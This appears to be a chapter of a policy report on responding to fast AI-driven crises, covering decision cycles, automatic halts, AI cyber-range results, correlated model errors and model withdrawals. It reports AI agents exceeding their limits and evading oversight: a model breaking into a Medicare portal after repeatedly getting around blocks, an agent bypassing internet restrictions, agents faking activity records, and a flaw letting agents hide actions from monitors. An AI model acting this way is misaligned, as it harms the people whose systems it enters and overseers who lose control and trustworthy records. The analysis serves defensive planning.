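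The objection is mostly right, and it suggests that planners should look to health services for substitutes. Health services already stockpile supplies, lend staff to one another and decide which patients to treat first. Reserve computing capacity, mutual aid and a priority list are more like those practices than like a central bank's lending.

But the financial rescue also influences plans that don't involve lending. Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to become technical authorities with formal roles in a crisis, and part of its case is that capable institutions already existed in 2008. Among them were central banks, which had expertise and legal powers but could also create the money that banks lacked. An AI safety institute with emergency powers might order a company to disconnect a dangerous model, but it couldn't supply a replacement to the hospitals that relied on it. The National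 Cyber Security Centre's role in the response to WannaCry is a better guide to what such an institute could do, because the agency's strength was technical knowledge.

Money was useful in the pandemic too, although it could not stop the virus. In 2020 governments and central banks supported businesses that had lost income to lockdowns, and many of them were still operating when restrictions ended. Similar support could keep the customers of a failed AI provider in business while engineers repaired the model.

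## Incidents faster than human decisions

Emergency lending saves a sound bank only if it arrives before the bank runs out of cash. Most crisis responses have a similar deadline, and their speed usually depends on how quickly people can notice the trouble, alert their superiors and meet to discuss it. When software spreads the harm, the harm may finish spreading before they can meet.

### The decision cycle and the doubling time

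The decision cycle is the time from the start of an incident to an effective action, and it covers detection, diagnosis (working out what is happening), decision and execution. Because these stages follow one another, speeding up a short one saves little time. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, a delay that better detection would not have shortened.

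Whether a decision cycle is short enough depends on how fast the harm grows. If an attack starts from one machine and the number of compromised machines doubles every D minutes, then after T minutes the number is

N = 2^(T/D)

Suppose the number of machines starts at one and doubles every 10 minutes. If a committee takes three hours to act, the number doubles 18 times and reaches 2^18, or about 262,000. An automatic halt after one minute would hold it to 2^0.1, barely more than one. But if the doubling time is three days, the number grows by only 3% in three hours, so an automatic halt gains almost nothing over the committee.

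| Doubling time | Compromised after 1 minute | After 3 hours | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | about 130 | every vulnerable machine | every vulnerable machine |
| 10 minutes | 1.07 | about 262,000 | every vulnerable machine |
| 1 hour | 1.01 | 8 | about 17 million |
| 3 days | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Growth like this ends when the attack runs short of targets. If only 50,000 machines are vulnerable and the doubling time is 10 minutes, the simple worm model gives about 42,000 compromised machines after three hours instead of 262,000. The benefit of a faster response therefore depends on how early it comes. A committee that acts after three hours instead of four saves about 8,000 machines, and one that acts after two hours saves another 38,000. Cutting the response time from a day to half a day saves none, because every vulnerable machine is already compromised by then. So a government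 could spend heavily on faster crisis meetings and gain nothing against a fast worm, though it might gain a lot against a slower one.

### Four fast incidents

Computer incidents could outpace human response long before current AI. The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The earlier Code-Red worm took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer's growth slowed after roughly three minutes because it had filled the available network capacity. It carried no code for stealing or destroying data, but its traffic overloaded networks and disabled database servers. Moore,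 Paxson and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that the worm spread too quickly for human response to be effective. Even a duty officer with full authority, already at her desk, would probably not have had time to act.

On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official inquiry. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. Slides presented that month by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market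 regulator, also date the rebound from the pause, which they list as the last event of the afternoon's fall (SEC, 2010).

The pause probably helped by giving other traders a moment to notice that prices had become absurd, although the timing does not prove that it caused the recovery. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market, so the pause did not help by stopping the seller. The regulator then extended pauses to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that under rules approved in June 2010, a 10% move within five minutes stops trading in a share for five minutes on every American exchange.

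Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, had no such pause on 1 August 2012, when a mistake in installing new code disrupted its system for sending orders. In 45 minutes, the SEC found, the system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. Unlike the harm in the worm example, this loss did not keep doubling. If it built up steadily, halving the response time would have saved about $230 million, a much smaller proportional benefit than in the worm example.

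According to the SEC, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a legal summary, notes that Knight had not linked it to its order system, so exceeding the firm's limits did not stop its orders. While trying to fix the fault, staff misdiagnosed it and removed the new code from seven servers where it had been working correctly, which made the problem worse.

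The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that people with phones and online banking can also move faster than a committee can decide. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure reports that depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and that managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008. Everyone understood what was happening at Silicon Valley Bank, but the response was slow. In the year before the run, the bank had not tested its arrangements for borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and it could not move collateral there quickly. Regulators closed it on Friday morning, and on Sunday evening the government announced that it would protect all the deposits. Officials had the weekend to decide what to do, a pause they would not have in a computer attack.

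The usual remedy for incidents this fast is pre-delegated action, in which the people in charge authorise a response beforehand and software or a junior officer carries it out as soon as a stated trigger occurs. The CME's pause is an example, and Knight's risk limits would have been another if the firm had connected them to any automatic control. The simulations of quarantine against Code-Red also favoured pre-delegated action. Planners preparing for fast AI shocks can therefore borrow a well-tested idea from financial exchanges and network engineers, rather than from health ministries.

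### How fast AI-driven attacks are

The best public measurements come from AISI's cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The Last Ones, one of these ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

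AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, including automated protection on individual machines, and nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but in December 2026 AISI announced that two other models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.

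Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack at that pace could start after staff leave for the day and finish before they return.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes an AISI post that calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about the models' ability, since more money or a human helper could improve on it. But a real attack could be slower, because the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, along with a Windows feature that protects passwords. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal services without breaking in first, and no security team, human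 or AI, was trying to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

An outside test gives some support to that warning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the contractor whose misconfigured tests featured in other incidents of 2026, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but its score for evading detection was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. If evasion continues to lag, defenders who are watching will often get a chance to act.

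Fifteen hours is slow compared with Slammer, because Slammer repeated one fixed attack, while an AI model has to work out each step, test it and sometimes build its own tools. Self-replicating agents are slow for the same reason. If every copy produced another each hour, roughly the pace in Palisade Research's experiments, a committee that met three hours after the start would face about eight copies. People could still cope with that if they knew about the first copy at once, but they usually don't, because intruders often go unnoticed for days. For the AI-driven attacks that researchers have measured so far, detection is a bigger problem than the length of the meeting.

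Two things could change this. One is further progress, since two models of the same family already differ as much as 42.6 hours and 15.4 hours. (AISI's better-known estimate, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, concerns the difficulty of the tasks, not how quickly models do them.) The other is attacks on many organisations at once. At $168 a run, a thousand attacks would cost $168,000 in computing, if each were as easy as Zero Energy and the attacker had a model without safeguards. The number of victims would not have to grow from one, so its doubling time would be of no use to responders. A national team able to handle three intrusions a day would be overwhelmed on the first day, however quickly it made decisions.

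The NCSC advises fixing flaws within hours instead of days, detecting intruders quickly, and being able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, concedes that none of this is new. But isolating a system within minutes in the middle of the night generally means letting software do it.

### What an automatic halt needs

Trading halts work because the trigger is measurable, the exchange controls the place where trading happens, and a false alarm does little harm. With AI agents, at least one of these conditions is often missing.

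A share price is a very good trigger because it is a single number that everybody accepts, and a 10% move in five minutes is rare. No single number describes what an AI agent is doing. A company could count new administrator accounts, connections to unfamiliar addresses or requests that other computers refuse, but agents doing legitimate work produce all of these. An agent's activity record may also be false, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with faking theirs.

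An automatic halt can slow an attack to a speed that people can handle, even if the attacker knows the threshold and stays below it. If software halts anything that doubles in under six hours, an attack that avoids the halt grows by at most 41% during a three-hour meeting. Somebody still has to notice the slow attack by other means, and a halt triggered by growth won't stop an attack that only needs to steal one valuable file.

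The Flash Crash showed the value of having a single place to halt trading. The CME could pause the E-Mini because all trading in it passed through the CME's own computers. Shares, however, traded on many exchanges with different rules. Only the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading when prices moved sharply, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this had made matters worse in a market split across several exchanges. Later rules therefore halt trading in a share on all exchanges at once.

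A developer that runs an agent on its own servers is in the CME's position. Even then, a halt can miss something, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A company that rents out models can cut off an account or a whole model, but it doesn't control the customer's other systems, which may keep acting on what the agent told them. Nobody can issue a general halt for an open-weight model running on stolen machines.

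Agents from different companies are also starting to deal with one another. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a study for the Australian government that predicts firms' agents will interact with those of suppliers, customers and unknown outsiders. If such a network went wrong, one firm could stop its own agents while the rest kept running, much as the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading alone. Stopping all the agents together would require an agreement among the firms and a channel for the signal. Exchanges had both because a regulator could order them to cooperate.

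False alarms matter because dangerous behaviour is rare. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, C the cost of a needless halt, and H the net benefit of a justified one. Halting is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose a provider runs a million agent tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, so it raises about 1,009 alarms a day and p is about 0.9%. Let H be $10 million. If a halt pauses only the flagged task and costs $10, it is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.0001%, so the provider should pause all 1,009 tasks. If a halt shuts down the whole service for an hour and costs $1 million, p has to exceed 9%, so one alarm does not justify it. The figures are invented, but a real monitor could easily be accurate enough to justify pausing single tasks without being accurate enough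 to justify shutting down the service.

This suggests automating the small pauses and leaving the big shutdowns to people, who can use the pause to find out what is wrong. The pause then has to last as long as the diagnosis. A joint advisory committee that reviewed the Flash Crash thought the CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Traders can see in seconds that a price is wrong, but responders may need hours to establish what an agent has been doing. A pause that long would disrupt, say, a hospital that uses the agent to schedule operations. Slow diagnosis therefore makes every false alarm more disruptive, which weakens the case for halting automatically.

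Automatic halts also give attackers a new option. Someone who wants to disrupt a hospital could imitate a rogue agent to make the hospital's own safeguards halt its systems, or set off false alarms every night until the staff raise the threshold. Market manipulators can try to trigger trading halts too, but they have to risk money to move a price, whereas an agent can send suspicious requests for almost nothing.

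### Defensive AI

AI can help defenders decide faster too. Language models helped Hugging Face with detection and diagnosis. If such a system cut diagnosis from hours to minutes, pauses could be shorter, so the provider in the example could halt more readily. AI could also monitor systems overnight for the many small firms that cannot pay people to do it. A defender has some advantages, since it knows its own network and can rehearse.

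Most of the danger in automated defense comes from acting on a diagnosis. Software that can isolate any machine needs powerful credentials, so an intruder who takes control of it could lock the defenders out. An attacker might also hide instructions in the data that the defensive system reads. If the system and the AI it guards depend on the same model, both could fail together.

Automated systems can also escalate by reacting to one another. In the Flash Crash, the fund manager's program set its sales as a share of trading volume, so it sold more when other programs raised the volume by passing contracts back and forth. Two firms' defensive systems might escalate in a similar way if each misread the other's scans and blocks as an attack and responded with more of them. This is speculation for now, but it is a reason to limit what defensive AI may do without a person's approval to minor,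 easily reversed steps, such as pausing a task or cancelling a password, and to keep it from acting on other people's systems at all.

### The Medicare portal

The argument so far has assumed that somebody knows an incident is under way. In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and nobody knew it was happening. The model was working on a research task about Australian spending on medicines, and the company was running it without its usual safeguards. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

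| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 29 days |
| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 4 days |

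OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. It told journalists that it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public tip-off inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

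A sceptic could fairly object that an automatic halt would not have helped here, because there was no alarm to trigger it. Even if diagnosis, decision and execution had been instant, the Australians would still have waited nearly eight weeks for OpenAI to notice the incident. The harm was not doubling either. The agent took internal files and statistics but no patient records, and the government regards the effect on privacy as minor. If most AI incidents are like this, planners should spend their money on monitoring and on getting reports to the people who can act on them, and worry less about responding a few minutes faster.

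The delay left the flaw in the portal unconfirmed until mid-September, and someone with worse intentions could have used it. OpenAI's first notice was also inaccurate, despite the wait for certainty. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Australia's government has since accepted a review's recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within fixed periods, according to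 UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

The sceptic is right that detection comes first, since a halt is useless without it. But the months of silence reflect how little OpenAI was monitoring its training runs in June. The News' *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company now monitors models in real time for unauthorised contact with the internet, and that this allowed it to warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare agent had also left signs that software could have measured. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, it repeatedly ran into blocks and got around them.

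A rule that paused any run after a certain number of refusals might have caught it. The rule would also have paused plenty of harmless research, because many websites turn away automated visitors, but an hour's pause does a developer little harm. The break-in itself seems to have taken no more than about an hour, before dawn in Australia, so a person who had to read an alert and ask for permission could easily have been too late to prevent it.

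## Responders who depend on the AI that failed

Responders are handing more of their work to AI, partly because software can act in the minutes before a person reads the alert. In an AI shock, though, their tools may run on the model that has failed.

Suppose a hospital uses one AI product to schedule surgeries and another, from a different company, to sort security alerts, but both products rely on the same model. A faulty update to that model would disrupt the surgeries and also the team that has to deal with the disruption. This would be a common-mode failure, as when two AI providers go down together because they share a cloud company.

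### Unavailable, wrong or hostile

A responder's AI tool can be unavailable, wrong in the same way as the failing system, or acting against the responder.

Responders may be unable to use an AI tool because the provider is down or because the model refuses the work, as commercial models did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack data in July 2026.

A responder's AI tool makes the same mistakes as the AI that failed when both have the fault that caused the emergency. If a model tends to overlook a certain security flaw, a programming assistant built on it may write code with that flaw, and a code checker built on the same model may miss it.

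A responder's AI tool can act against them by hiding evidence, raising false alarms or helping the attack. An intruder may have taken control of the tool, or it may run the same model as the agents it is supposed to watch and behave as they do.

Staff usually notice within minutes when a tool is unavailable. They can find shared errors by checking some of the tool's answers against other evidence. If a tool wrongly clears 5% of 10,000 activity logs, someone who rechecks 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. But a hostile tool could be right about 9,999 logs and wrong only about the one that records the attack. The same check would have a 0.6% chance of finding that error, and the tool's excellent record would give staff a reason to stop checking.

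Monitoring of AI agents has had weaknesses of this kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. During such an attack, the monitors might have seemed to be working normally. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

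### What a second backup is worth

If two backup systems are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from causes that disable both. These shared causes disable both systems 0.1% of the time. Their separate failures, at 0.9% each, overlap 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008% of the time. Both are down about 0.11% of the time in total, about 11 times as often as if their failures were independent.

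| Arrangement | Share of time with no backup | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two backups, independent failures | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two backups, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| Three backups, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
| Two backups, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.02% | 1.7 hours |

A third backup gains less than an hour a year, while removing most of the shared causes gains nearly eight hours. But shared causes can be hard to find. While testing its defences, OpenAI discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times, attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on systems built with Node.js, Bun or Envoy, which are separate pieces of web software. A company that ran its main service on one and its backup on another could easily have thought the two were independent.

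### Facebook, Rogers and CrowdStrike

Responders lost tools they needed for the repair in three earlier outages, none of which involved a failure of AI.

On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet. Engineers lost their normal remote access, the separate network they kept for emergencies, and many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. They had to go to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed them down.

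Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had a similar problem on 8 July 2022, when an outage affected more than 12 million customers. Its engineers managed the network through the network itself, and its staff used Rogers phones to talk to one another. The company had to send some of them SIM cards from other carriers.

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Some repairs required recovery keys stored on servers that had also crashed.

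### How much responders rely on AI

Emergency managers are only starting to use AI. In the RAND podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), researcher Jessica Jensen cites a nationwide US study by Argonne National Laboratory, which found in 2025 that very few emergency managers had or used AI products. A year later, anecdotal evidence suggested that they were experimenting widely with AI within the limits their organisations set.

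Jensen and her colleagues found 1,179 AI products that could help with emergency management, most of them for the response phase. Nearly all need a steady internet connection, which a disaster may cut. Many also depend on another product, so one company's outage could disable several tools at once. Her co-author Glen Woodbury adds that managers don't always realise that their forecasting, mapping and translation tools already contain AI. Managers who don't know this are unlikely to arrange a substitute. However, many forecasting and image-analysis tools don't use the leading language models, and would probably keep working if one failed.

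Security teams have gone further in adopting AI. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations had used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws in two months. Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations to the project, and Red Hot Cyber lists US government agencies among the participants. OpenAI expects AI models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models.

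OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), one set of classifiers inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. For likely violations of critical boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still make the final decision, but mostly about cases that AI has selected.

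Relying on AI may be sensible in most emergencies but a mistake in an AI shock. Suppose a tool cuts the time to diagnose an incident from ten hours to two, but staff get out of practice and need 20 hours when it fails. If it fails in 1% of incidents, diagnosis takes 2.2 hours on average, so the team should use it. In an AI shock the tool is much more likely to fail, because the same fault may cause both the shock and the tool's failure. If the chance of failure is above 44%, diagnosis takes more than ten hours on average, which is longer than if the team had never used the tool. The tool's reliability in floods and ordinary cyberattacks is therefore not enough to show whether responders should depend on it in an AI shock.

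### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using two companies' models protects against shared errors only if the models err on different questions. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied this issue in software, where engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that a majority vote would correct most faults. The 27 versions of one program they tested failed together far more often than chance would explain. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites their experiment as a reason to measure diversity instead of assuming it.

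*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a related argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring algorithm can look best to each user yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments, because everyone makes the same mistakes. They called this algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended the concern to foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many products. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with the same model or training data will tend to fail the same people.

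Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models answering harder questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. A responder who buys the two best models may therefore get less diversity than she expects.

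Copies of one model are especially poor checks on one another. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent ones. A simulated market of ten such agents was no more accurate than a single agent.

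*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It found an average error correlation of 0.77 and concluded that the models behave like a single source with some noise. The models are now old, and the method exaggerates how alike they are. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, errors can correlate even when forecasts don't. Two people who independently picked a random number between 40% and 60% for every question would have an error correlation of about 0.99.

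Variation in question difficulty can produce a similar illusion. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If they err independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions. But if half the questions are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 65%, both are wrong on about 6%, even if neither model influences the other and they share no fault. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared and some of it reversed. They also warn that if all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions that expose it simply look hard, so allowing for difficulty can hide the weakness. Their data could not distinguish between the two explanations.

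A responder needs to know whether another model would have caught the mistake more than why the models agreed. An unfamiliar emergency will probably consist mostly of hard questions, and in the example both models are wrong on 12% of those. The cause of the agreement still affects the remedy, since a more diverse set of models may help with a shared blind spot but not with a question that nobody can answer.

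Mixing models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently, and the benefit depended heavily on the choice of models. Even a well-chosen combination fails if every model reads the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives the examples of a corrupted search index and shared instrument readings. If an intruder has altered the logs, three models from three companies may all conclude that nothing happened.

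### Withdrawing a model in an emergency

Governments or companies may respond to a dangerous model by switching it off, which can also take a working tool away from responders.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing for cyber defence. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

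Outside users therefore lost access, in Fable 5's case for 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On that day Anthropic was still arranging access for other partners, including foreign ones.

Red Hot Cyber reports that the suspension left defenders of critical infrastructure without Mythos 5. This probably did little harm, because their access had lasted only three days and Anthropic's other models kept running. Those presumably included Mythos Preview, which had found the 10,000 flaws. A sudden withdrawal would do much more harm after a year, once security teams had built their procedures around the model.

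The report that prompted the order described flaws that Fable 5 had found, and Anthropic objected that other public models could find them too. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, who could switch to those models, but it took a better tool away from defenders. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it applies to any withdrawal that covers only one of several similar models. Anthropic's fix, a new filter, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging as dangerous more often.

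OpenAI's September pause mostly affected OpenAI itself. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped that training run and later decided to pause other work with its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the announcement, which covered all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a model, so this could be read to include customers' agents. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that customers kept access throughout.

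September was not the only time OpenAI's own researchers lost tools. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. In mid-August a significant number of these projects were still on hold, according to Help Net Security, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to secure systems before other work. The pause had evidently interrupted some safety research.

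Giving defenders or safety researchers priority access makes sense when the danger is that other people will misuse a model. Governments and developers could agree before an emergency on who regains access first, and might exempt some responders from the withdrawal altogether. But if the model itself has become unreliable or hostile, an exemption would leave responders relying on it.

### Several providers, offline procedures and drills

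The obvious remedy for an outage is a second provider that doesn't share a cloud company or other parts with the first. The customer has to pay for a second contract, adapt its software to both models and keep testing the one it rarely uses. A second provider gives less protection against errors that both models make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how often the models fail together, and measuring again whenever one of them changes. A large bank could do that, but a county emergency office probably couldn't.

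An organisation can also keep an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did. The model will work without the internet, and no company or government can switch it off remotely. It will usually be weaker than the best commercial models, and somebody has to buy and maintain the hardware. Most of the emergency products RAND examined already require technical help that small offices often lack. For those offices, printed contact lists, paper forms and a radio may be a more realistic backup.

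Manual drills keep people able to work without AI. One day each quarter would take just under 2% of a full-time employee's working days. In the diagnosis example, if drills kept the manual time at ten hours, a team that knew the tool had failed would be no slower than one that had never used it. Drills also reveal forgotten dependencies, such as recovery keys stored on a server that can't start without them. Drills help less when the amount of work has grown with the tool. A team that uses AI to sort 5,000 alerts a day can't sort them by hand, however well it practises, so it also needs a rule for which alerts to ignore.

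If the tool is hostile, staff may not know that they should switch to the backup, so they need other measures. They can store activity records where the tool cannot alter them, and have people investigate a few incidents from the original evidence without seeing the tool's conclusions. They can also limit what the tool may do by itself. This slows the response, and speed was the main reason for using defensive AI.

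### Sick doctors and lost email

Emergencies have always disabled some of the people who respond to them. The WHO estimated that COVID-19 may have killed about 115,000 health and care workers by May 2021, and many more were too ill to work. WannaCry left much of the NHS without email while staff were trying to find out what had happened. An AI shock that makes tools unavailable would be similar, so the familiar remedies of spare staff, paper records and backup communications should still work. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also wanted these remedies.

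Shared errors have precedents too. Before 2008 many banks measured risk in similar ways, and their investments looked diversified until they lost value together. Intelligence agencies have also had responders who worked for the other side. In the late 1980s the FBI assigned one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, to look for a Soviet spy in its ranks. Hanssen was himself spying for the Soviet Union, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001.

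The objection is right about unavailable tools and mostly right about shared errors. It is weaker for hostile tools, because in the earlier crises most responders were still loyal and able to do the work, and AI could change that. A nurse with COVID-19 does not help the virus avoid detection, and the FBI had thousands of loyal agents who could eventually investigate Hanssen. If one model did most of the security work at thousands of organisations and was hiding evidence, every copy would have the same fault, and there might be too few people with the skill to check them. Most organisations do not yet depend on AI this heavily, but they would be much closer to it if models came to do most security work, as OpenAI expects.

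## Harms that cannot be undone

Most crises cause some permanent losses, and crisis planning allows for them. Before the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, Soviet authorities had executed at least two of the men he betrayed. But the FBI survived, and after the arrest it could work out what he had given away and tighten the checks on its own staff. Crisis planning is much less prepared for a harm that leaves nobody able to carry out such reforms.

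Recoverability means being able to return to an acceptable state after a harm without unbearable sacrifice. The new state can differ from the old one, as when a flooded town rebuilds on higher ground. People who draw lessons from past crises usually assume recovery is possible. Those who drew lessons from COVID-19 or WannaCry were writing afterwards, in societies that had recovered.

### Restoration, reconstruction and inquiries

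Recovery is a standard stage of the crisis cycle, so plans that follow it assume there will be something to recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts the cycle for AI systems that have escaped human control, starting from the version that NIST, the American standards agency, wrote for computer incidents.

Organisations often set targets for recovery. A hospital might decide that it can manage without its appointments system for four hours and tolerate losing 15 minutes of data. These targets make sense only if a clean backup exists and people who know how to load it are available.

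Rebuilding after an earthquake depends on help from places the earthquake did not reach. Such help was already hard to get during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, because almost every country wanted the same medical supplies at once. If a harm cut off power and communications everywhere, no undamaged region would be left to send help.

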